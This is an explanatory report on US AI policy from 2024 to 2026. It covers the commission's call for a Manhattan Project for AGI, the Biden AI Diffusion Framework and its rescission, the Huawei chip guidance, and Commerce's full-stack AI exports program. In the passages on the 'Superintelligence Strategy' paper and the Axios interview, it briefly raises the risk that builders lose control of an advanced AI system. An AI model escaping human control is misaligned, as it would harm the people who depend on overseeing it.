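# US policy on the race to AGI and the export of American AI, 2024 to 2026

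## November 2024: a commission calls for a Manhattan Project for AGI

Since late 2024 the US government has faced two linked questions about artificial intelligence and China. One is how hard to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI as good as or better than people across all cognitive tasks. The other is how many American AI chips and models other countries may buy. The questions are linked because most leading models run on chips of American design, so where the chips go affects who can compete.

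Chips are the part of AI that a government can most easily control. Researchers publish their algorithms and change employers, and a finished model is a file of numbers (its weights) that a thief can copy. Chips must be physically shipped, and few firms can supply the best ones. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them, mainly in Taiwan. The weakness in this control is remote access, since a company can rent chips in a foreign data center without possessing them.

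The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls. An exporter of a controlled item needs a license, and the rules often set a presumption that officials will approve or deny the application.

In October 2022 BIS began requiring licenses for advanced AI chips bound for China, with a presumption of denial. The rule covered only chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia kept selling its best products there with slower data links. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-speed test and made total processing performance (TPP) the main measure. TPP is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The strictest control starts at a TPP of 4,800,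 or lower for chips with high performance for their size. BIS also extended the license requirement to more than 40 other countries to make diversion to China harder.

### What the commission proposed

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) published its *2024 Report to Congress* on 19 November 2024, while these controls were in force. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security. The commission has twelve members from both parties and can only advise. All twelve voted for the report, which put AGI first among its 32 recommendations.

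The commissioners wrote that Congress should "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". The Manhattan Project was the secret American effort that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War.

The commission's definition of AGI has a flaw. It covers systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and then adds that they would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Those are different bars. A system that merely equals people meets the first and fails the second, so it is unclear when the program would have succeeded. (The Washington Times (2024) and the trade outlet MeriTalk both quoted the definition with "usurp" in place of "surpass".)

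The commission named two actions. The first was for Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and to fund those contracts. Federal agencies rely mostly on annual appropriations, and a company that has to build a power supply and a data center before it can train a model wants a customer committed for more than a year.

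Congress would also direct the secretary of defense to give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating. This is the higher of two ratings in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which requires companies in the United States to fill rated orders before their ordinary business. A DX order could have put the program ahead of Nvidia's other customers and other buyers of electrical transformers, but it could not have increased chip production at TSMC's plants in Taiwan.

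The recommendation has no budget, deadline or lead agency, and it sets no safety or security conditions on what the companies build. Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, published by Reuters on the day of release, that the commission stressed public-private partnerships but offered no specific investment strategy.

Matt Chessen, a former US diplomat now at RAND, and Craig Martell, the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, estimate in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that the Manhattan and Apollo programs each cost about 0.4 percent of US output a year, or around $100 billion in today's money. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in 2025, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate cited in *Two Loops*, a USCC staff paper (Luong 2026). So even an AGI program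 on that scale would have cost less than a third of what the four companies were already spending.

The text is ambiguous about whether the commission wanted a government AGI program or government support for private laboratories. "Acquiring" a capability suggests that the state would end up holding it, but the listed actions give money and priority to companies. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who brought the idea to the others, told Axios in early 2025 that it "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Kuiken added that the Manhattan Project and Apollo had both worked through contracts with industry.

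That is historically fair, since firms such as DuPont built and ran much of the Manhattan Project. But the government owned the plants and the bomb, and it is unclear from the recommendation and the interview who would own the model.

### Is China racing to AGI?

Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, told Reuters on the day the report came out that China was racing towards AGI. The 793-page report gives almost no support for this claim. It mentions AGI only a handful of times, each time in recommending that the United States build it. The commission found that China was advancing quickly in AI but was still behind. The United States and its partners led in advanced chips, and the United States led in total computing power and in models. The report also contains basic technical errors, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed.

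The commission's proposal reminded critics of the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and defense officials warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The warnings helped justify a large buildup. Later intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens.

Evidence since then has mostly gone against Helberg's claim, and some of it comes from the commission's own staff. Luong's paper of March 2026 explains that the Chinese phrase usually translated as "artificial general intelligence" refers in official documents to broadly capable AI, without the comparison to human minds. Chinese planners tie it to goals such as factory productivity. In Luong's account, China is relying on widespread adoption and constant iteration, while the leading American laboratories are relying on ever more capable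 models. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers (Chan 2026). Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes Chinese developers as competing in other ways, partly because of limits on the industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities.

This is not conclusive. Some Chinese companies say they want AGI. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told investors in February 2025 that it was the company's primary objective. Luong also leaves open whether Beijing prefers its present course or has adapted to a shortage of chips. If it has adapted to a shortage, it might choose differently with more chips.

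Kuiken's defense holds even if Helberg was wrong. He told Axios that the commissioners should assume "at any time we are going to be surprised" by how far China had come, and that they shouldn't wait for the intelligence agencies to report it. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a model close to the best American ones, which seemed to support his point. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, called the timing of the release helpful to an administration considering tighter export controls.

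This argument justifies watching China closely but not starting a crash program, because no evidence about Chinese intentions could ever count against it. R1 is also weak evidence of a Chinese state project to build AGI, since it showed only that a Chinese laboratory could get near the frontier with limited computing power.

### Apollo, sabotage and the marathon

Chessen and Martell want a national AGI program but object to modeling it on the Manhattan Project. They think a secret, military-led effort would make the public distrust AI. They cite nuclear power, which by their count has killed eleven people in the United States in 70 years, but whose growth was still slowed by its association with the bomb. They also think a contest over who can build the most favors China, which planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding generating capacity five times as fast as the United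 States.

The proposed alternative to a Manhattan Project is modeled on Apollo, the civilian program that put people on the Moon. It would fund AI education and help for small businesses, similar to the extension offices that advise farmers. It would also fund safety work, shared data, energy, and research that companies neglect because they are busy with generative AI. The program would include diplomacy with China to keep the competition from escalating.

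These criticisms apply only partly to the commission's text. The recommendation doesn't call for secrecy, and Kuiken cited Apollo as a precedent alongside the Manhattan Project, so the dispute seems to be partly about the name. The other criticisms hold. The secretary of defense is the only cabinet officer in the recommendation, and the only stated aim is to reach AGI first. Nothing in it would help a hospital or a school use what the program built.

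In "Superintelligence Strategy" (March 2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang raised a harder problem, which is that a bid for monopoly invites sabotage. In their view, China would know roughly how an American crash program was going, because the data centers are too large to hide. China would expect to be at America's mercy for good if the program succeeded, and to suffer along with everyone else if the builders lost control of the system. It would therefore have a reason to stop the program before it finished, and could escalate from espionage and cyberattacks on training runs to physical attacks on data centers. The three call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They would rather deter bids for monopoly, keep chips and weights away from terrorists,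 and build up chip manufacturing at home.

The argument holds only if China believes both that AGI is close and that it would be decisive. It also proves less about the commission's proposal than it first seems to, because private companies are openly building the same enormous data centers, and a rival that feared the outcome would have reason to sabotage those too. A Manhattan Project would add a declaration that the US government intends to win, which could still matter a lot to a Chinese government that had not yet decided whether to race.

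Axios asked the commissioners about the danger that people might lose control of AGI, and neither Kuiken nor Schriver offered a safeguard that the program would have to meet. Kuiken granted that there were "definitely risks along the way" but then turned to who should hold the technology, saying, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." Asked whether a race called for more regulation, Schriver said that the administration was not "completely allergic" to it and that complacency was the greater worry.

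The underlying disagreement is whether the race has a finish line. Kuiken thinks it does, and warned at the hearing on the report of a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China got to AGI first, according to The Washington Times. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) argues instead that national security officials are training for a sprint when the real contest is a marathon, won by the country that puts AI to use most widely. Chessen and Martell agree on this point. They expect AGI to be useful in countless fields, and they call the idea of a "wonder weapon" dangerous.

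The argument depends partly on how AGI is defined. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, defines it more loosely than the commission does, as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. AI can reach that level gradually, in one field after another, and two countries can reach it within months of each other. The commission defines AGI as better than the best people at everything, which sounds much more like a single event. If such a system could speed up the development of its successors, a short lead might grow into a long one, and Kuiken would have a point. But the atomic bomb is a poor precedent for a permanent lead, because the American monopoly lasted four years and Soviet spies helped to end it.

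Both contests may be going on at once. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, told the House select committee on China in June 2025 that there were two races: a familiar great-power competition for commercial, military and political advantage, and an unprecedented race toward superintelligence (Beall, 2025). The RAND paper is mostly advice for the first race, and the commission's recommendation is a plan for the second.

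### What came of it

Congress does not appear to have created the program. When Schriver and Kuiken were presenting the report to lawmakers in early 2025, Congress was busy with the budget. The closest Congress came to responding was the defense authorization act of December 2025, which required the Pentagon to form a steering committee to study and plan for advanced AI, including AGI.

The executive branch continued to back private companies. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The government was paying as a customer, and the sums were tiny compared with the $100 billion a year that a Manhattan-scale effort would cost. The AI Action Plan, published the same month, focused largely on clearing obstacles for American companies and helping them sell abroad. By August 2026 some people in Washington were asking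 whether the government should own part of the laboratories, but for a different reason. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) treats such stakes mainly as a question of how to distribute the wealth that AI creates.

The Genesis Mission comes closest to the proposal, at least in its language. President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025, calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform, and to use it to train scientific models and build AI agents that can test hypotheses and automate research. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific and technical challenges, and 270 days to show the platform working on one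 of them.

The order creates a federal program that uses federal computers, and it draws a wartime comparison. The program's goal is faster science in fields such as fusion and materials, and the order doesn't set AGI as a target. The commission had asked Congress for funding and a DX rating for the AI industry, but an executive order can't appropriate money, and this one gave no DX rating. The program is closer to the Apollo program that Chessen and Martell had in mind, a public program with particular uses, though it is much narrower.

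In October 2026 the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force", an AI task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In its documents of late 2026, the administration used "super intelligence" as a label for AI in general, without implying that any system exceeds human ability. The announcement is therefore not evidence that the government had taken up the race to AGI that the commission called for.

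The commission seems to have dropped the idea since. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) highlights ten recommendations, and the nine public ones include no AGI program. The tenth, on "advanced technology competition" with China, is in a classified annex and may include one. The crash goal in the public list is for quantum computing, called "Quantum First" by 2030. On AI, the commissioners wanted BIS to require tracking technology on advanced chips, and to let Chinese customers rent the more powerful ones through the cloud, under supervision, instead of buying them.

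The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's next report, *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), came out in November 2026 and has a chapter on China's bid to control AI "from wafer to weights". Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a summary of the 30 recommendations, mentions no AGI program, even though Schriver and Kuiken, who had proposed one, were by then the commission's chair and vice chair. It lists security reviews for Chinese open-weight models in sensitive American uses, and a requirement that exporters of advanced chips to China certify that the sales don't take manufacturing capacity that American buyers need. The commission found that China's military was still trying to get Nvidia's best chips and, according to Stan (2026), in *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips*, credited export controls with keeping that military behind.

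## January to May 2025: the AI Diffusion Framework and its abandonment

The commission's proposal was about building AI at home. A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which governed how many American AI chips the rest of the world could buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set it out in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an interim final rule that took effect on 13 January 2025, with BIS asking for comments afterwards. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it.

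Earlier controls tried to keep even small numbers of advanced chips out of China, while the Framework covered large numbers of chips going anywhere else. BIS reasoned that training a leading model takes thousands of chips in one cluster, so a government that decides where the big clusters go has considerable influence over where the leading models are built. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a RAND paper by Lennart Heim published the day after the rule, calls computing power a "strategic leverage point" for shaping how AI spreads. BIS also worried about diversion. Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries, and could get around any partial list of countries by moving to one that wasn't on it.

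### Three groups of countries

The rule required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country. BIS sorted countries into three groups, which commentators called tiers.

Companies in 18 allied countries and territories could keep buying chips without a license or a limit. Ten were members of the European Union: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The others were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. BIS said it had chosen places whose governments guard against diversion and whose companies would use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. The exemption depended on who owned the buyer as well as where it was, so a data center in Germany with a Polish parent company didn't qualify. Buyers also had to certify that they wouldn't transfer the chips outside the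 group or rent an outsider enough computing power to train one of the most advanced models.

BIS kept its existing presumption of denial for the arms-embargoed countries. The law firm Perkins Coie lists 22 of them besides Macau, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

Every other country, from Malta to India, got the same starting allocation of 790 million TPP in total for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100s. BIS would presume approval of license applications until a country reached its allocation, and would refuse them after that. A government could double its allocation by reaching an agreement with Washington on protecting the chips.

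Small orders needed no license and did not count against a country's allocation, as long as the buyer received no more than 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. The seller had to notify BIS and ship directly to the buyer rather than through a distributor. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders in this category. That counts orders rather than chips, and one order for a large data center can contain more chips than hundreds of orders from universities. The exception did not limit the number of buyers in a country, so a smuggler could have abused it by ordering through enough shell companies.

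BIS treated models trained with 10^26 operations or more as the most advanced. If H100s run at 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed, which is typical of a large training run, 1,700 of them (the small-order limit) would need almost five years to perform that many operations, and 50,000 (the national allocation) would need about two months. The small-order exception was therefore harmless for a single honest buyer, but a country that put its whole allocation into one cluster could have trained a model at the 2025 threshold. BIS was counting on the most advanced models to need more computation over time. It noted that leading developers were increasing the scale of their training several-fold each year, and it held the national allocation fixed until the end of 2027.

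### Approved data center operators

The national allocation covered only buyers without special approval. Companies that met BIS's security standards could apply for one of two authorizations that allowed much larger numbers of chips.

A "universal" authorization was open to companies based in the United States or the 18 allies. With one approval, a company could build data centers anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries, provided that it kept most of its computing power close to home. Take an American cloud company that owned one million identical controlled chips:

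- It had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States.
- It had to keep at least 750,000 in the United States and the allied countries together.
- It could put up to 250,000 in the rest of the world, with at most 70,000 in any single country there.

The company would therefore have needed at least four countries outside the allied group to place all 250,000 chips. (BIS measured the shares in TPP, so a mixture of old and new chips would change the counts.) A Japanese company of the same size would have faced the 75 percent and 7 percent limits but would not have had to put any chips in the United States.

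A "national" authorization was open to companies based anywhere except the arms-embargoed countries. Each company's limit in each country started at 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in the first quarter of 2025 and rose to 5.064 billion (about 320,000 H100s) in 2027. BIS chose these figures to keep the companies about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models. Several authorized companies could operate in the same country, and their chips didn't count against that country's allocation.

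A country could therefore have hosted far more than 50,000 chips. With two approved national operators, a country in the middle group could have had 640,000 H100s by 2027, plus its ordinary allocation and whatever American cloud companies installed. But an American agency had to approve the operators of all the extra capacity after what BIS called an "intensive application process", and a government could get very little computing power without Washington's approval.

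### Model weights

BIS controlled the export of AI model weights for the first time. It required a license to export the weights of any closed model, meaning one whose developer has not published the weights, if the model was trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS would presume denial of license applications for exports outside the allied countries. It argued that a single leak could be permanent, and that anyone who stole the weights could also remove the model's safeguards.

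American and allied companies could still store their own model weights in most of the world if they met security conditions, so an American laboratory could run its best model from a data center in Brazil. Foreign customers could still use the model over the internet. The control also applied to models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject to US rules.

Open-weight models were exempt. BIS knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open one, because there would be little reason to steal them. The threshold would therefore rise whenever anyone, American or Chinese, published a stronger model. Under the rule, an American company would need permission to send its weights to a single Mexican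 customer, but not to post them online for anyone to download.

### Would the caps have worked?

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in BIS's press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), that the rule was meant to keep frontier training in the United States and closely allied countries while spreading American AI around the world. The White House wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails". These aims conflict, because the easiest way to spread American AI is to sell chips to everyone who wants them. Barath Harithas wrote in *The AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that the rule might be "the most ambitious exercise of technological statecraft in modern history". Export controls on China and a few other countries had become a general system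 for deciding who could import chips, how many, and where they could put them.

Nvidia, which had over 80 percent of the market for the chips in question, attacked the rule on the day it came out. Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs, called it "sweeping overreach" and a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret", according to Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration* (2025). Two trade groups, the Semiconductor Industry Association and SEMI, had already written to President Biden to complain, as Virtualization Review's *Nvidia Blasts Biden AI Move* (2025) reports.

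Finkle (2025) also argued that the rule would restrict "mainstream computing applications" and could derail economic growth worldwide. This is the weakest part of Nvidia's case. BIS let sellers ship gaming cards and other chips that weren't designed or marketed for data centers to most of the world without a license. A hospital or a university would rarely need more than 1,700 H100s in a year. The caps affected buyers of very large clusters, who were also Nvidia's most valuable customers.

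The complaint about secrecy has more merit. The White House said it had spent ten months talking to companies, members of Congress and foreign governments, but BIS never published a draft, and export control law didn't require it to. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), considered the rule the work of a broad interagency process and expected Trump administration officials to share the motives behind it. The new officials did share the worry about diversion, but they didn't want the caps.

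In Europe the main objection was to the list of allies, which left out 17 of the EU's 27 members. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists them: the three Baltic states, Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary, Austria, Slovenia, Croatia, Romania, Bulgaria, Greece, Cyprus, Malta, Portugal and Luxembourg. Goods are supposed to move freely within the EU's single market, but a French company that bought chips under the exemption had to promise not to pass them on to a Polish one. The European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said in their *Joint Statement* that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) objected that the rule treated NATO allies unequally. Israel, Mexico and Switzerland were also in the middle group.

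BIS gave two general tests for the exemption but didn't explain why Spain passed them and Portugal failed. A company in Lisbon could apply to be a national operator, so the practical harm might have been small. Still, BIS was asking Portugal and the other governments without the exemption to help prevent diversion while telling them publicly that it trusted them less than their neighbors.

The most serious objection was that caps would push buyers towards Chinese suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. issues worldwide crackdown on using Huawei Ascend chips* reports that Nvidia worried limits on American chips would let Chinese AI platforms take their place. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in Washington on 30 April 2025 that Huawei had made "enormous progress" and that "China is right behind us", according to NTD's *US Issues Huawei Chips Warning, Signaling New AI Diffusion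 Rule*.

In the short run this seems unlikely. Chinese companies were setting up foreign subsidiaries to get American chips, which suggests that Huawei couldn't supply even them, let alone the rest of the world. Over a longer period the objection is stronger. BIS published no allocations beyond 2027 and planned to review them every year, so a government planning a national data center couldn't know what it would be able to buy for the next upgrade. That uncertainty was a reason to look for a second supplier, even one with worse chips. Engineers who have moved their programs to Huawei's chips may also not want to move them back.

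Defenders of the Framework replied that American AI could spread without unlimited chip sales. Heim points out that the Framework positions computing providers from allied countries to lead globally. A country that used up its chip allocation could still rent from an American cloud company with chips in that country, so it wouldn't need to turn to Huawei. This answers the worry about market share fairly well, but it does much less for governments that want to own their data centers, and those governments are the most likely to consider a Chinese offer. BIS also saw an advantage in keeping the largest clusters and newest models close to home for a while, which would allow time to study each generation's risks before it spread.

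Nobody can settle the question from experience, because the caps never came into use.

### The announcement of May 2025

On 13 May, two days before exporters had to comply, the Commerce Department dropped the Framework. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, reports that the department said it had "initiated" a rescission. BIS later replaced the press release with another version, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), which has "announced a rescission" instead.

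Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the Framework. BIS said that it planned to publish a regulation "formalizing the rescission" and would issue a replacement later. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) therefore described the announcement as a formal signal of an intention to rescind. Until BIS published a formal repeal, the Framework would legally remain in place but go unenforced.

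BIS gave reasons similar to those of the rule's critics. It said that the requirements would have stifled innovation and burdened companies, and that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". It didn't say whether it still wanted to keep frontier training in the United States and allied countries.

In practice, exporters went back to the controls of December 2024. They could again ship any number of chips to a Polish or Swiss company without a license. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which the October 2023 rule already covered, still needed a license for each purchase, and no published allocation showed how much they could expect.

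### Three guidance documents

BIS published three documents with the announcement. They explained how BIS interpreted its existing rules and where it might bring enforcement cases, but they created no new rules.

The *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) addressed remote access to chips. BIS warned that a company might need a license to supply chips to a cloud provider, or to support the provider's work, if it knew that the provider would train AI models for a Chinese company and that the models were for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Such knowledge is hard to prove, because a customer with these plans is unlikely to disclose them. BIS also threatened to put foreign companies that trained such models on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, even without proof of a violation. The Framework's certification for allied buyers had been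 stricter, because it barred them from renting out enough computing power to train the most advanced models, whatever the customer's purpose.

*Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) listed 11 warning signs for sellers. They included a customer who had bought no advanced chips before the controls of October 2022, a delivery to a home address, and a data center that couldn't confirm it had the power and cooling to run what it had ordered. BIS recommended extra scrutiny for data centers of 10 megawatts or more, enough for roughly 7,000 H100s. BIS was now relying on sellers to investigate their own customers, whereas under the Framework it would have counted large exports itself.

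The document that caused trouble, BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), named three of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, the 910B, 910C and 910D. General Prohibition 10 forbids people to buy, use, store, finance or service an item if they know someone has broken US export rules in connection with it. BIS argued that Chinese companies had probably designed these chips with American software, or made them with equipment derived from American technology. In that case, Huawei would have needed a license to send its designs to the factory, and the factory would have needed one to send back the finished chips. If they lacked these licenses, anyone who knew this and used the chips could face fines or prison. BIS made an exception for people who obtained a chip only to analyze it.

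The Trump administration had removed the caps on American chips and was now warning foreign companies against using Chinese ones. The warning indirectly addressed the fear that buyers would turn to China.

In its original press release, BIS went further than in the guidance, stating that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, as Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip 'Anywhere' Breaks Its Rules* (2025) reported. Within days, BIS replaced that sentence with one about alerting industry to the "risks" of using the chips, and left the release date unchanged. The new wording was closer to the guidance, where BIS had written that using the chips "risks violating" the controls and that they were "likely" the product of a violation. The revision did not change the legal position, though companies reading it would have had less cause for alarm.

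China's commerce ministry had protested that the guidance broke the understanding the two countries had just reached at trade talks in Geneva, and it said that the measure's "discriminatory nature" remained, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025). On 21 May the ministry warned that anyone who carried out or helped carry out the American measures might be breaking China's law against foreign sanctions, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025). A company with business in both countries could now face American penalties for using Huawei's chips and Chinese penalties for refusing to use them.

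## July 2025 to November 2026: exporting the American AI stack

When the Trump administration dropped the Framework, it didn't say how it would handle chip sales to most of the world. It gave part of the answer in a national AI strategy on 23 July 2025. *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) says in its introduction that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits.

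The export chapter of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), archived by AGORA, argues that other countries want AI and will turn to America's rivals if the United States doesn't supply it. The White House said that would be an "unforced error". The plan therefore recommends exporting the full "stack" of hardware, models, software, applications and standards to every country willing to join an American AI alliance.

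The claim about standards depends on how hard it is to switch suppliers. According to the Washington Examiner's *America has a plan to win the AI export race*, an opinion piece in favor of the policy, a country that builds its hospitals or power grid on American AI also adopts American rules for privacy and security, and later finds the choice "nearly impossible to reverse". Chips alone don't have this effect, because a buyer can run Chinese software on them. The Institute for Progress' *America's AI Exports Program* (2026) makes this point in arguing for cloud services over hardware sales.

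The same plan recommended tighter chip controls. Officials were to explore using location checks on advanced chips, work with intelligence agencies to find diverted ones, and write new controls on the components of chipmaking machines. Allies were supposed to adopt American controls and not "backfill", meaning sell China what American companies can't. Against allies that did, the White House proposed using secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export law to foreign goods made with American technology.

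Selling chips to friendly countries is compatible in principle with denying them to China, but the two goals conflict when a friendly country resells its chips or rents them to a Chinese company. The Framework's country tiers were meant to solve this problem.

### Country by country in the Gulf

The administration had already tried another approach in May 2025. The week Commerce dropped the Framework, President Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and announced agreements on AI and investment. The largest AI project was a 5-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build and American companies would help operate.

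Under this approach, officials negotiate the number of chips and the security conditions with each government. They can fit the terms to the buyer and ask for something in return, such as investment in the United States, but the process is slow. The Institute for Progress notes that American officials spent a year on high-level talks with the Emirates before the president's visit, even though the Gulf states are rich and already had favorable regulations. It doubts that the government could do the same in dozens of countries at once. Exporters still needed licenses after the announcements, and Commerce did not authorize G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips until November 2025.

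### From an order to a program

The president signed Executive Order 14320 on the day the plan came out. The order set out an approach that might work in more places: Commerce would invite groups of companies to propose full-stack export packages, and other agencies would support the packages Commerce selected. The Federal Register (2025) lists the financial tools as loans and loan guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance, and feasibility studies.

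Commerce had until 21 October 2025 to call for proposals. It announced the program that day, but a week later it published 28 questions for the public instead of a call, including which countries should come first and whether foreign companies could take part. It then extended the comment period at companies' request, as the International Trade Administration's *Press Releases* show, and received 238 comments. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the rollout as delayed and "sometimes marred by confusion".

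The call opened on 1 April 2026, more than five months late, and closed on 30 June. Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Commerce aimed to decide on each application within 60 days of finding it complete, which would have put the last decisions in late September.

The US government named the first 33 consortia on 16 November. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) reports that 19 companies lead them, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, and that several lead more than one. By then the American AI Exports Program had become the American SI Exports Program, matching the administration's new label for AI.

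### What a consortium must offer

Commerce set out the rules in the Federal Register (2026). Each package must cover five layers:

1. AI hardware and related infrastructure, including chips, servers, networking and cloud services.
2. Systems for preparing and labeling data.
3. AI models.
4. Security for the models and systems.
5. Applications for particular uses, such as healthcare or farming.

Salesforce's package, for example, runs on the company's own cloud service, with data tools from Informatica and models from Salesforce and other companies, according to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. Customers would use them through Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. A foreign buyer doesn't have to take all five layers.

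Commerce presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51 percent of the value of its hardware layer comes from manufacturing in the United States. It can still accept a package below that threshold or reject one above it. A strict 51 percent minimum could have excluded many packages built around Nvidia's chips, because TSMC makes most of those chips in Taiwan and they account for much of the cost of an AI server.

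The limits on foreign companies are firmer. A consortium's lead company, called the anchor member, must be American and have no foreign parent. Americans must own and control at least 51 percent of the company that owns the AI model. An open-weight model from a country such as France could still qualify if an American company installed and supported it, but a Chinese one could not. No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a "country of concern", a category in US law that includes China. A consortium must disclose hardware from suppliers in those countries but doesn't automatically have to remove it.

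In exceptional cases a foreign company can supply the model or the largest share of the hardware layer, but only in a package for its own country. A Japanese cloud company could do so in a package for Japan, but not in one for Vietnam. Commerce calls such companies "National Champion Enterprises". The press has used nearly the same term for American companies. *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’* (Stan, 2026) covers a separate plan to name more than two dozen champions and help them sell abroad.

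Commerce selects packages that it decides serve the national interest. It considers compliance with the rules, the goals of the executive order, national security, and cybersecurity. It doesn't score or rank proposals, and it can approve any number of them. Applicants must name a target country or region but don't need a buyer.

### What designation brings

A designated package goes on a "menu" that American diplomats and trade officials show to foreign buyers. The companies may also get introductions to foreign governments, priority review of export license applications, and priority referrals to the federal lending agencies. Commerce promises "one or more" of these, and only when officials think the benefits serve the US interest.

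A place in the program doesn't guarantee a license, a loan or a customer, and Commerce can also support a competitor, including one outside the program. Priority licensing may be of no use to a company selling software to Germany. It matters most to a company shipping advanced chips to a country where they need a license. It may matter more since Commerce issued a new chip rule, on the day it named the consortia, requiring licenses for five more countries, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

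Commerce opened a second route on 30 November for companies that already have a specific deal in mind. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia*, these "on-demand" consortia need to supply only the layers the deal requires. A cybersecurity company that wants to protect a foreign bank's AI system can therefore apply without finding partners to supply chips and models.

### Pax Silica

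The State Department runs a related effort called Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals to finished chips. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, launched it in December 2025. As a commissioner in 2024, he had said that China was racing to AGI. Pax Silica is meant to secure the materials and factories needed to make the American AI that the exports program is meant to promote abroad. It also gives Washington a forum for the Action Plan's other request, that allies protect their technology as the United States does.

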